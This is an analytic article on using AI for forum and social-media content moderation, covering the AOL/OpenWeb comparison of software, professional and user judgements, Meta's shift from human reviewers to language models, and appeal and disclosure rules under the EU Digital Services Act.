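A community that wants more control than a prompt gives it could train a model on its own past decisions, which tends to match moderators better than prompting does. If it runs an open model itself, the standard also stays fixed until the community retrains it. But the model would apply the moderators' standard, including the parts they might not defend in public. As a partial remedy, moderators could publish a table of phrases and scores, like those Kim and colleagues made from subreddits' removals, and let members object to it. The model would also keep enforcing old norms until someone supplied newer decisions.

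Voting on posts involves far more people, and Reddit's members already do it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite research showing that votes are good at identifying content a community appreciates, but also that voting can spread misinformation and further marginalize minorities. The second problem is serious for civility, because if most members enjoy mocking a small group, the mockery will score well. Votes could still help rank posts for review, but they are a poor substitute for a rule that protects minorities.

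Members could instead vote on the rules. Researchers who followed Reddit communities found that members' opinion of how their community was run improved immediately after it added a rule, but the effect diminished after six months. Communities may add rules when something has gone wrong, so some of the improvement could have happened anyway. The finding also doesn't show whether members care who wrote the rule. It suggests that a new rule won't satisfy people for long by itself, and a vote on the text wouldn't change the model, its instructions or its threshold.

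A jury can deal with particular posts. The forum picks a few members at random, shows them a post with its thread, and follows the majority. The result depends partly on who is picked. If 40% of members would remove a certain joke, a jury of seven will vote to remove it about 29% of the time, so two members could tell the same joke and get different verdicts. A model may be more consistent, but only because it gives one side's answer every time.

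Seven readers per post is far too many for everyday moderation, but it is practical for setting a standard. If juries of seven judged 200 old posts at ten seconds per reading, the members would spend just under four hours in total, or longer if they read the threads properly. Moderators could then run Rules Hub's preview on the same posts and compare its results with the juries' verdicts before deciding which rules it may enforce by removal. The sample would need to include plenty of banter, dialect and quoted abuse, because a random 200 would be mostly comments that nobody would dispute.

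## AOL's comment sections: users, AI and professionals judge the same comments

Reddit hasn't published how often Rules Hub agrees with a community's members or its moderators. Barnoy made that kind of comparison at AOL, an American news portal. He took ten uncivil comments from its comment sections and compared what the moderation software and paid moderators did with them to what 863 registered users would have done. The users' choices were closer to the software's than to the professionals', but this doesn't support the software as strongly as it seems to.

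### How OpenWeb handles a comment

AOL's comment sections run on OpenWeb, which also supplies the moderation. Filters score the language of each new comment, using Perspective as one of several signals. According to OpenWeb's *How Multi-Layered Moderation Influences Positive Commenting*, the system also factors in the writer's past behavior, so two people may get different treatment for the same words.

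The system either published each comment in Barnoy's study and sent it to a moderator to check, or held it until a moderator approved it. A professional therefore made the final decision on all ten comments, which is unusual. OpenWeb's *Answering Your Most Frequently Asked Questions* explains that staff usually review a comment only if a user appeals, members flag it or the software can't interpret it.

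OpenWeb's customers can also change how strict the software is. Paul Thurrott, who runs a technology news site, writes in *Behind Thurrott.com* that readers kept complaining about the default settings, which rejected adult language. He deleted words from the block list one by one until OpenWeb told him that each type of violation had its own sensitivity setting. He then moved profanity and obscenity to medium and wanted insults and toxicity on high. At AOL, too, the software's decisions depended on the settings someone chose as well as on what it could detect.

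### Ten comments, three sets of decisions

OpenWeb chose the comments in consultation with Barnoy's team, picking two typical examples of each of five categories, including doxxing (publishing someone's private information). OpenWeb then emailed its registered users a survey that showed the text of each comment and asked whether to leave it on the site or remove it. Respondents did not know what the software or the moderator had done. They made 8,588 decisions in all.

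Users chose to publish in 66.1% of those decisions. The software published seven of the ten comments, and the professionals published five. Barnoy reports most of the individual outcomes, and the others can be calculated from his totals.

| Comment | Users who would publish it | Software | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing, A | 90.9% | Published | Published |
| Doxxing, B | 77.7% | Published | Blocked |
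| Personal attack, A | 83.0% | Published | Published |
| Personal attack, B | 56.4% | Held | Blocked |
| Violence, A | 82.4% | Published | Published |
| Violence, B | 50.5% | Held | Blocked |
| Sexually explicit, A | 66.6% | Published | Blocked |
| Sexually explicit, B | 45.4% | Published | Published |
| Hate speech, A | 58.0% | Published | Blocked |
| Hate speech, B | 50.3% | Held | Published |

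The software and the professionals disagreed on both hate speech comments, in opposite directions. A stricter setting might have made the software hold comment A, but it would still have held comment B, which the professional approved. So the professionals weren't simply applying the same scale with a lower threshold.

The software and the professionals agreed on both comments containing personal attacks, the category closest to ordinary incivility. That is mildly encouraging for a forum that wants software to enforce "be civil", but two comments are too few to establish much. The software held one of the attacks and the professional blocked it, but most users would have published it.

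### Why both agreements are weak

Users agreed with the software in 64.7% of decisions and with the professionals in 54.3%. Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because users and software both chose to publish most comments. If their decisions were unrelated, both would publish 0.661 × 0.700 = 46.3% of the time, and both would decline to publish 0.339 × 0.300 = 10.2% of the time. Before rounding, these add up to 56.4% agreement by chance, so kappa is (0.647 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564), or 0.19. For users and professionals, chance agreement is 50.0% and kappa is 0.09.

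A system that published everything would have matched users' judgements 66.1% of the time, slightly more often than OpenWeb's software did, but with a kappa of zero.

Neither the software nor the professionals could have done much better, because the users disagreed so much with each other. A site has to make one decision per comment, and either decision on Violence B would displease about half the users. A site that followed the majority on all ten comments would still have matched only 67% of the users' decisions. By the same figures, no set of ten decisions could have reached a kappa above about 0.28. Compared with that maximum, the software's 0.19 looks less poor, but the professionals' 0.09 still looks low.

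The software's lead over the professionals is also fragile. It comes entirely from the four comments they treated differently, and without one of these, Doxxing B, the gap in agreement falls from 10.4 percentage points to 5.4. Barnoy gives a narrow margin of error for the gap, 9.2 to 11.4 points, but this reflects only which users were chosen. A different ten comments could have produced a much smaller gap or reversed it.

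He also found that 523 users agreed more with the software, 118 agreed more with the professionals, and 222 agreed equally with both. Again, users' general leniency explains part of this difference. A user who wanted to publish everything would have made the same decision as the software on three of the four disputed comments, regardless of their content.

### Toxic, but not enough to remove

After each decision, users picked a reason from a list or wrote their own. For 38.2% of decisions to publish, they said the comment wasn't toxic. For another 34.8%, they said it was toxic "but not enough to justify removal", and for 7.8% they cited free speech.

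If we add those concessions to the decisions to remove, users objected to the comment in about 57% of all decisions but wanted it removed in only 34%. This is a problem for any system that removes comments for toxicity. If a classifier predicted perfectly which comments each user would find objectionable and removed them all, about 40% of its removals would still go against that user's wishes.

The survey may have exaggerated this tolerance because it offered only two choices, leaving a comment alone or removing it. A user who would have preferred a warning or a collapsed comment may have chosen to leave it alone as the milder option.

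Users who wanted a comment removed didn't always agree on why. In 84.4% of these decisions, they named one of the five categories, but nearly four in ten of those choices differed from the category the comment was supposed to represent.

In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) also found little demand among Americans for moderating toxic posts. But the 572 Austrian internet users Wiesner (2026) surveyed for *Tackling (misleading) incivility online* generally favoured deleting insults, according to Barr's summary. They also trusted human moderators more than AI.

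### What closeness to users is worth

Barnoy warns against reading the results as proof that the software was more accurate or more legitimate than the professionals. The doxxing comments show why he is right. Someone whose home address appears under a news story has little reason to care that most strangers would have left it there. Users who saw only the text may not have known whether the information was private or what anyone might do with it. Majority opinion is a poor guide when nearly all the harm falls on one person, though it is a reasonable guide to how much swearing a forum should allow, because everyone reads the swearing.

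The professionals also had rules to apply. OpenWeb (2021) bans threats, hate speech, attacks on individuals and the release of private information on every site it serves, with some leeway for comments about public figures. Publishers can add rules but can't waive these. A moderator who shared the users' tolerance would still have had to block some comments the users wanted to keep, and would have had to answer for leaving up a threat. This doesn't prove that the professionals applied the rules well. Only one professional judged each comment, and another might have decided differently.

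The software had the easiest job of the three because a moderator would look at any doubtful comment it published, whereas a user's vote to leave a comment up was a final answer. A professional later blocked three of the seven comments the software published. On a site with no professionals, those three would have stayed up unless someone reported them. The study therefore supports using the software to decide which comments wait for review, but it doesn't show how well the software would do if nobody reviewed its decisions.

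OpenWeb ran the survey and paid modest research expenses, but it had no control over the analysis. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent AOL's readers. Barnoy can't say how any particular model performed, because the software combined OpenWeb's own tools with outside services. OpenWeb has since advertised Aida, a moderation algorithm based on a language model, and it may behave quite differently.

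### Members and moderators on Reddit and Facebook

Missing context may not explain the disagreement at AOL, where users saw no thread or article, because a study that supplied context found much the same thing. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) surveyed 798 members of a subreddit where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. They showed members reported comments, along with the original post and the comment being answered, and asked what they would do as moderators.

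Members liked the rules, rating four of the five above 4 out of 5 on average, including the rule against rudeness and hostility. They were much less happy with how moderators applied them. For most rules, members wanted comments removed far less often than moderators removed them, and the correlation between members' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from only 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule. Two members also took opposite sides from each other on 87 of 238 comments reported as rude or hostile. Reported comments are more contentious than most, so agreement across the whole subreddit is probably higher.

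The researchers then showed members the written rules and asked which comments broke them. Members now found violations about as often as moderators removed comments, but they weren't much better than before at picking out the same comments. They seem to have learned from the rules how strict to be overall, but not which comments to remove. The same could happen when a forum gives its rules to a language model, so a removal rate that matches the moderators' wouldn't show that the model removes the same comments.

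Moderators weren't consistent either. When four of them judged 134 old comments, pairs of moderators disagreed about 15% of the time, and the moderators disagreed with the subreddit's original decisions 26% of the time. Members who saw the same comments disagreed with those decisions only slightly more often, 30% of the time.

The gap can be wider when a company moderates people whose politics and language are very different from its own. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the Palestine-Israel conflict, and had ten Arab annotators judge each one. About 60% of annotators saw no violation of Facebook's written standards, and 71% would have left the posts up. So at least one in ten saw a violation but didn't want the post removed, as was true of many AOL users. Facebook users supplied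 the posts and may have picked deletions they resented, which would inflate both figures.

### Accuracy depends on whose decisions count

The ten AOL comments show how much an accuracy figure can depend on whose decisions are treated as correct. The table shows how often each set of decisions matches the professionals' decisions, and then how often it matches the majority of users. A held comment counts as blocked.

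| Decisions | Correct by the professionals' standard | Correct by the users' majority |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWeb's software | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Professional moderators | 10 of 10, by definition | 4 of 10 |
| Publishing everything | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The software scores 60% whether it is judged against users or professionals, but the two groups agree on only three of the six comments. Of the three comments the software held, one was a false positive by the professionals' standard and all three were by the users'. Better software wouldn't settle which error rate is right, because someone first has to decide whose judgement counts. The users' majority is also a shaky standard, since fewer than ten votes out of about 860 decided two of the comments.

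Users also differ from one another. At AOL, age, gender, education and ethnicity explained at most 3% of the variation in whether people sided with the software or the professionals. But small differences can add up over many comments, as *Whose Judgments Count* (Chen and Lee, 2026) found with 16,221 Americans who had rated 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Judging identical comments, women wanted removal 33% of the time and men 30%. Black respondents wanted removal 35% of the time and Asian respondents 39%.

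Chen and Lee used these ratings to simulate moderation by teams of 20, with one member deciding each comment. They then measured how much this reduced the toxicity that each group perceived. When men's share of the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With a team matched to the age, gender and education of Reddit's moderators, who are mostly men, the reduction was larger for men (15.0%) than for women (12.1%). With a team that resembled the US population, it was larger for women (17.5%) than for men (14.9%). The simulation leaves out a forum's rules, appeals and context, and the comments were deliberately contentious, so these percentages don't describe any real site. They do show that whom a classifier protects depends partly on who labels the comments used to train or test it.

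*Jury Learning* (2022) proposes choosing openly whose judgement the system follows. Its method trains a model to predict how each annotator would label a comment. Whoever runs the system then specifies the makeup of a jury, and the model predicts that jury's verdict. The jury might, for example, include more women and Black jurors because they are common targets of harassment. In a trial, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the decisions.

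A jury that mirrors a forum's membership may still be unsuitable for enforcing civility, because it can leave a minority less protected from abuse. In Chen and Lee's simulations, when five people voted on each comment, Black respondents remained less protected than white ones until Black people made up about 60% of the pool. A forum that relies on juries to protect a minority may therefore have to give that group far more seats than its share of the membership.

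## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with AI

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is handing much of the work of its paid content reviewers to language models. Although its sites are social networks, people argue under Facebook posts and in Facebook groups much as they do on Reddit or under news stories. Meta's change is the largest recent attempt to replace the people who review such comments with AI.

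Moderation is easier to automate at Meta than on a subreddit in one respect, because an AI system has less local knowledge to replace. A subreddit's volunteers enforce their own rules among people whose habits they know, while Meta's reviewers are employees and contractors who apply one global policy, the Community Standards, and usually know nothing about the people involved. But Meta's system has to work in a great many languages, and it can be good in some of them and bad in others.

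### From finding posts to judging them

The first task software took over was finding violations. Of the hate speech Facebook removed around 2018, when it began publishing enforcement figures, its AI found 24% before any user reported it. By the second quarter of 2020 the share was 95%, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*. Both figures are shares of the hate speech Facebook removed, so they don't measure how much it missed.

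People still judged many doubtful posts and usually heard appeals. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It would deploy each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. The company wrote that AI "doesn't replace human judgment" but helps to apply it more consistently.

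Four people familiar with Meta's plans told the Financial Times that by June language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to 凤凰网科技's summary of the report, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). They expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta planned to cut human review further by the end of 2026, by more than 90% for some kinds of content. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives this as a share of staff, but it is a share of the work. The remaining tenth could well be the slowest cases, which would need far more than a tenth of the reviewers.

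### How many reviewers have gone

There is no public count of the reviewers AI has replaced. The contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, before the March announcement, and said it did so because its contract with Meta had ended. A union that is suing both companies calls the layoffs retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) links later layoffs in Ireland and Spain to AI, but also reports that the platforms were moving some of the work elsewhere. Other people may therefore have replaced some of the reviewers who were laid off.

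Meta's best-known job cuts covered the whole company. In *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), Reuters revealed a plan to have AI agents do much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, in May 2026, but the night before the layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round. Internal data suggested that the agents weren't producing the expected results. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026), changes to the company's code had risen 220% in a year, while new or upgraded features rose only 36%.

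*Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the advocacy group APC, says the layoffs reached the integrity teams, which deal with abuse on Meta's sites, but the 8,000 figure is not a count of moderators. The setback with coding agents is poor evidence about moderation, which is a very different job. Meta evidently didn't think the setback applied to moderation, since the Financial Times reported the faster move to AI review a month after the layoffs.

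### What employees told the Guardian

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had gone badly, and one called it "really a mess" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They said the AI systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and took down posts that broke no rule, and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

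Accounts conflict on how far teams had shrunk. Harrison Dupré writes that some had two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from bdnews24.com, reports that they were cut by half or two-thirds. A team of 30 would have 20 people left after the smallest of these cuts and ten after the largest.

The same bdnews24.com report includes a count by Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's sites in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. However, it can only count the cases it learns about, and it may be learning about more of them because it has become better known. The count also doesn't show whether AI made the decisions or whether the takedowns had anything to do with civility.

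Meta replied that everyone is subject to the same rules, that "any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless", and that users can appeal. Some employees had raised the suspicion of political bias by suggesting that opaque AI systems could obscure contentious decisions. Meta's reply addresses that suspicion but not the complaint about languages, because a system without political bias can still misinterpret posts in Turkish.

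The complaint about appeals is harder to assess. In March Meta also launched an AI assistant that explains, usually in under five seconds, why a post was removed and how to appeal. Users may well get an explanation faster but wait longer for someone who can reverse the decision. Users in the EU have a legal right to appeal, but that right is less useful if the team that understood the case has been disbanded.

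### 13% fewer mistakes, 10% more violations

Meta also told the Guardian that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. These results are Meta's main evidence that the systems work.

If both figures come from the same posts, this is a real improvement, because a higher threshold alone can't both reduce wrong removals and catch more violations. Meta's earlier gains were less convincing. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on speech and cut back enforcement. It later reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%, but Social Media Today objected that less enforcement was bound to produce fewer mistakes.

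The 2026 improvement is probably modest, though. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement on Facebook in the first half of the year at about 91%. If human reviewers have the same precision, 910 of every 1,000 removals they make are right and 90 are wrong. With 10% more violations found and 13% fewer mistakes, the AI would make 1,001 correct removals and 78 wrong ones, a precision of about 93%.

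Meta's published averages don't suggest a collapse in precision. In 2025, precision was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to Meta figures quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. By mid-2026, when language models were reportedly handling half of the reviews humans used to do, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If the new systems had been deleting harmless posts everywhere, precision should have fallen, provided Meta measured it well. The employees may be describing a problem that started later, or one confined to places too small to affect a global average.

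### Compared with whom, and judged by whom

Meta's statement doesn't identify the humans in the comparison. They could be specialists who know the country in question, or contractors with a few seconds per post and a poor grasp of the language. Outperforming the contractors would be a good reason to replace them, but not the specialists. The comparison also depends on which posts were reviewed. If people received the cases that were too difficult for older software while the AI was tested on a broader mix, the people would make more mistakes even if they were better reviewers.

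Meta hasn't explained how it determined which decisions were mistakes. If it counted decisions reversed on appeal, making appeals harder would lower the count. If its own staff labelled the test posts, the result depends on their training. Meta has acknowledged this effect in its estimates of prevalence, the share of views or posts that involve a violation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in the estimated prevalence of violent content on Facebook that year to training that helped labellers recognise it more accurately. A year later, Meta gave largely the same explanation for a rise in bullying and harassment.

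*Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Meta has also begun using AI to help estimate prevalence and will publish results in its next reports. This should allow much larger samples. But a model that mistakes an Arabic idiom for a threat may make the same mistake when it checks the removal, and so count the error as a correct decision. Meta hasn't said whether AI labelled the posts in the test comparing AI with humans.

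The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that abuse and threats against American politicians had risen after Meta relaxed its rules. Meta responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. Both claims can be right, because abuse of a few hundred lawmakers could multiply without changing a figure for the whole site.

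### How an average can hide one group's errors

An average over all languages can likewise improve while moderation gets worse for speakers of one language. Suppose a site reviews 100,000 acceptable posts, 90,000 in a widely spoken language and 10,000 in a less common one, and human reviewers wrongly remove 5% of each. The site then switches to an AI system that wrongly removes a smaller share of posts in the first language and a larger share in the second.

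| Invented example | Acceptable posts | Wrongly removed by people | Wrongly removed by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger language | 90,000 | 4,500 (5%) | 3,600 (4%) | −20% |
| Smaller language | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 750 (7.5%) | +50% |
| All posts | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 4,350 (4.35%) | −13% |

The site could truthfully announce 13% fewer mistakes while its employees rightly complained that the system was failing speakers of the smaller language. The gap between the languages could be much wider without changing the 13% figure. If the AI wrongly removed 3% of posts in the larger language and 16.5% of those in the smaller one, more than three times the human rate, the total would still be 4,350 mistakes.

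The 250 extra people whose posts the site wrongly removes in the table's smaller language also need someone who can read their appeals. If the site dismissed the reviewers who spoke that language because the average improved, it has made these errors both more common and harder to correct.

No public evidence establishes that this has happened at Meta. The employees gave examples and impressions rather than rates, and people who handle complaints mostly see the decisions that went wrong. The employees also have reason to resent a system that threatens their jobs. Still, their claim could be true even if Meta's percentages are accurate.

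Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. This is a good argument for using AI in smaller languages, because someone whose language had no reviewers may be better off with a mediocre AI than with nobody. Meta also says the systems can adapt to slang, code words and niche subcultures. But covering a language only means that the systems will produce a decision in it, and Meta hasn't published error rates for each language.

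Publishing error rates for each language would help a great deal but wouldn't expose every gap. A single rate for English would hide the false flagging of African American English, and a single rate for Arabic could hide similar differences between dialects. The Arab annotators who reviewed deleted Facebook posts for Magdy and colleagues would have left most of them up, so Meta would also need to consider whether native speakers agree with its labels.

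### Insults and harassment in Meta's figures

The average may also combine different kinds of violation. The results in the March announcement cover scams, celebrity impersonation, sexual solicitation and stolen accounts, but not insults, bullying or hate speech. For sexual solicitation, Meta says the AI caught twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

AI's success at detecting scams is a poor guide to how well it can enforce civility. In one of Meta's examples, the AI recognised a fake shop by its odd web address, unusually low prices and genuine logo. Those clues are all on the page, and their meaning doesn't depend on whether someone is joking. By contrast, when Meta first published the prevalence of bullying, its managers Davis and Bhattacharyya (2021) wrote in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* that it was one of the most complex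 problems to address "because context is critical".

If the 13% covers every kind of violation, a large improvement on scams could outweigh a decline on insults, just as the larger language outweighs the smaller one in the table. Worse results elsewhere could also hide an improvement on insults.

Meta publishes some figures separately for civility offences. The hateful conduct page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* shows how prevalent such content is, how many posts Meta acted on, how many of those decisions users appealed, and how many posts it restored. Bullying and harassment has had its own prevalence figure since 2021. But Meta reports precision only as an average for each site, and compares AI with humans only by an overall average.

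The numbers of appeals and restored posts are therefore the closest thing to an outside check on how the AI handles insults. However, a low number of restored posts would be weak evidence that the AI is accurate, just as a low number of reversals is weak evidence of accuracy on Reddit.

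## Reasons and appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), large platforms such as Meta's must tell users in the EU why they removed a post and let them complain. Software alone may not decide the complaint, and users can also ask an outside body to review the decision. The law lets platforms automate the removal itself, so a person has to be involved only if someone complains.

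### What sites must disclose and explain

Any site that hosts users' posts must describe its moderation tools, including any "algorithmic decision-making" and human review, in its terms of service. A forum that replaces a keyword filter with a language model would have to change that description, and tell its members if the change is significant.

When a site removes, hides or demotes a post, or suspends an account, the Act requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must name the rule, explain why the post breaks it, set out the facts behind the decision, and disclose whether software found the post or helped to decide. Sites need not send one for bulk commercial spam, or if they have no contact details for the user. Husovec (2024) points out in *Fair Moderation Process* that software may write the statement, and he expects the biggest platforms to automate it.

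Larger sites must also report on their moderation at least once a year. For automated tools, the report must cover their purposes, the safeguards and "the possible rate of error". The article doesn't require a separate rate for each dialect or community, so a single average would satisfy it.

Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. They must decide those complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means". In *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, Enarsson (2025) concludes that EU rules in effect require a mix of automation and human oversight, because they call for both speed and attention to context.

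### Which forums escape

Small companies are exempt from the reporting and complaint duties. Under EU rules, a company is small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A large newspaper may also be exempt from the complaint duties, because the Act gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a feature that can be merely ancillary to the main service. The table shows the duties as adopted in 2022.

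| Duty | Small company's forum | Large newspaper's comments | Large company's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe automated moderation in the terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give reasons and disclose automation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report error rates every year | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have staff supervise complaints | No | No, if comments are ancillary | Yes |
| Deal with outside dispute bodies | No | No, if comments are ancillary | Yes |

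A small forum therefore has to explain each removal but doesn't have to hear appeals. Husovec warns that the duty to explain could be burdensome, and an obvious way to reduce the work is to have a language model draft the explanations. The law may thus encourage small forums to automate explanations, but it doesn't guarantee their members a person to complain to.

Posting in a private group where a person approves each new member does not count as publishing to the public, so the complaint duties don't apply there. The Act covers services "normally provided for remuneration", so it may not cover a hobby forum with no income.

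It is unclear how the Act applies to volunteer moderators. The Act defines moderation as something "providers" do, and it requires reasons when a post is illegal or breaks the provider's own terms. A volunteer who deletes a joke under her subreddit's rules isn't Reddit's employee, and Reddit didn't write the rule. But Reddit gives her the power to delete posts and requires users to accept her decisions. No court or regulator seems to have settled the matter, and *European regulatory frameworks on election disinformation* was still mapping how EU law might apply to community-governed sites. The case for applying the Act is stronger when moderators use Reddit's Rules Hub, because the company's own system then judges the post.

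### One comment, from notice to dispute body

Suppose a company with 300 employees owns the gardening forum where someone wrote "Well done, genius. You've killed another one." A reader who doesn't know that the comment is about a cactus reports it.

If a reader reports a comment as illegal, perhaps because insulting someone is an offence in some EU countries, the report counts as a formal notice. The company must confirm receipt, decide what to do, and tell the reader the result and whether software was involved. If the reader only complains that the comment is uncivil, the company applies the forum's own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms.

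The forum's language model reads a comment without the rest of the thread and removes it under its "Be civil" rule. The writer gets a statement that names the rule and discloses that software made the decision. She complains, explaining that she was teasing a friend about a plant. If her explanation shows that the comment broke no rule, the company must restore it without undue delay.

If the company refuses, she can choose any dispute body that a national regulator has certified for such cases. She can also go to one without first complaining to the company. The service costs her little or nothing, and if she wins, the company pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to cover the company's costs unless she acted in obvious bad faith. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases.

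The company has to engage with the dispute body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. Husovec describes the arrangement as a system of second opinions, and the fees are meant to make mistakes expensive enough that platforms improve their own reviews. The writer can still go to court. If the company had left the comment up, the reader who sent the notice could have used the same dispute process to try to get it removed.

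Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how these steps work in practice and gives no sign that they have been amended. The centre, a certified dispute body, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. In one case, TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, and the user challenged the suspension. The centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted its recommendation to restore the post and cancel the strike against the account.

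The centre's decisions take 65 days on average. That may be worth the wait for a user who has lost an account, but people will have stopped reading a thread by the time a deleted joke is restored to it.

### How often appeals succeed

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users challenge. According to the European Commission, users have filed 165 million internal appeals since the right to appeal took effect, and 30% were successful. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports a higher rate, based on more recent figures from the very large platforms' official reports.

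| Who decided, and when | Decisions | Decided against the platform's original decision |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, since the right took effect (European Commission) | 165 million | 30% |
| Very large platforms, July to December 2025 (Maynard) | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Dispute bodies, January to June 2025 (European Commission) | over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| Dispute bodies, July to December 2025 (Maynard) | 7,770 | 85.5% |
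| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026, all decisions | 10,285 | 88% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, same period, only posts it could review | 2,907 | 59% |

The last two rows differ because a platform that doesn't send the disputed post loses by default. Appeals Centre Europe made 7,378 default decisions, most of them about suspended accounts. These may also explain much of the 85.5%, so that figure is poor evidence that platforms judge posts badly, though it may be better evidence that they don't cooperate. The rulings aren't binding, so a user who wins by default may get nothing.

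People with good grounds are more likely to complain, so even 39% isn't an error rate for moderation as a whole. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 comments, each by a different person, and 50 of the removals are wrong. If 25 of the 50 people whose comments were wrongly removed complain, along with 38 of the other 950, the platform should reverse 25 of the 63 decisions it reviews, or about 40%, although only 5% of its removals were wrong.

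The average also combines very different businesses. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions users challenged and YouTube 10%, while SHEIN, an online shop, reversed 94%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes, so Maynard left it out of the 39% average.

Few of these figures concern civility. When users asked Appeals Centre Europe to restore posts removed as hate speech, it sided with them in 35 of the 77 cases it could review. For harassment and bullying, it did so in 17 of 40. It disagreed with platforms more often when they had left reported hate speech up, in 1,006 of 1,433 cases. Campaign groups as well as individuals submit such cases, and they may pick the clearest ones. Still, the result suggests that an appeal system shouldn't be judged only by how many deleted posts it restores, because the targets of abuse also need a way to challenge mistakes.

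None of these figures separates decisions by software from decisions by people. Platforms must send their statements of reasons, including whether they used automation, to the Commission's public database, so a comparison should be possible in principle. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman write in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the vast majority of decisions open to complaint are fully automated, but give no number. The high reversal rates may therefore mostly reflect software mistakes, but they don't prove that people would have made fewer.

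### How people judge decisions by AI

One reason to involve a person in appeals is to catch mistakes. Another is that users may find a person's decision easier to accept. The experiments give some support to the second reason, mainly in doubtful cases.

For *Shall AI moderators be made visible* (2022), Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues told nearly 400 people that they were testing a new social network. Over two days, participants saw a harassing comment that was either plainly harsh or ambiguous. The site attributed its moderation to other users, to AI or to no specified source. Participants trusted the AI's decision less and thought the system less accountable, but only when the comment was ambiguous, according to Newswise's *Users question AI’s ability to moderate online harassment*. The experiment had six versions with only about 65 people in each, so it could have missed a small difference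 in the clear cases. But the pattern makes sense, because recognising a plain threat takes little judgement.

People don't trust all human moderators equally. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) showed each participant four decisions, attributed one each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. Participants considered the expert panel more legitimate than the algorithm or the jury, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. Having a person confirm a removal may therefore not calm an angry forum member.

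*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites other research that found no significant difference in perceived fairness, transparency or trust between human and AI moderators.

*Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) describes an experiment by Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School and his collaborators, in which participants played users who had had a post removed. Participants thought less of language models than of people as moderators, but AI agents that explained the decision and talked them through the platform's policy could build trust. Bernard gives no numbers, so the size of either effect is unclear, and people playing a role may react more calmly than people who have had a real post removed.

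Moderation decisions need better explanations. Magdy and colleagues cite a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed, in which 37% didn't understand why and only 18% considered the removal appropriate. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that language models are more promising for explaining decisions and separating easy cases from hard ones than for pursuing accuracy. It contends that people may never agree on the right answer in hard cases, so the quality of the reasons and the fairness of the process matter more.

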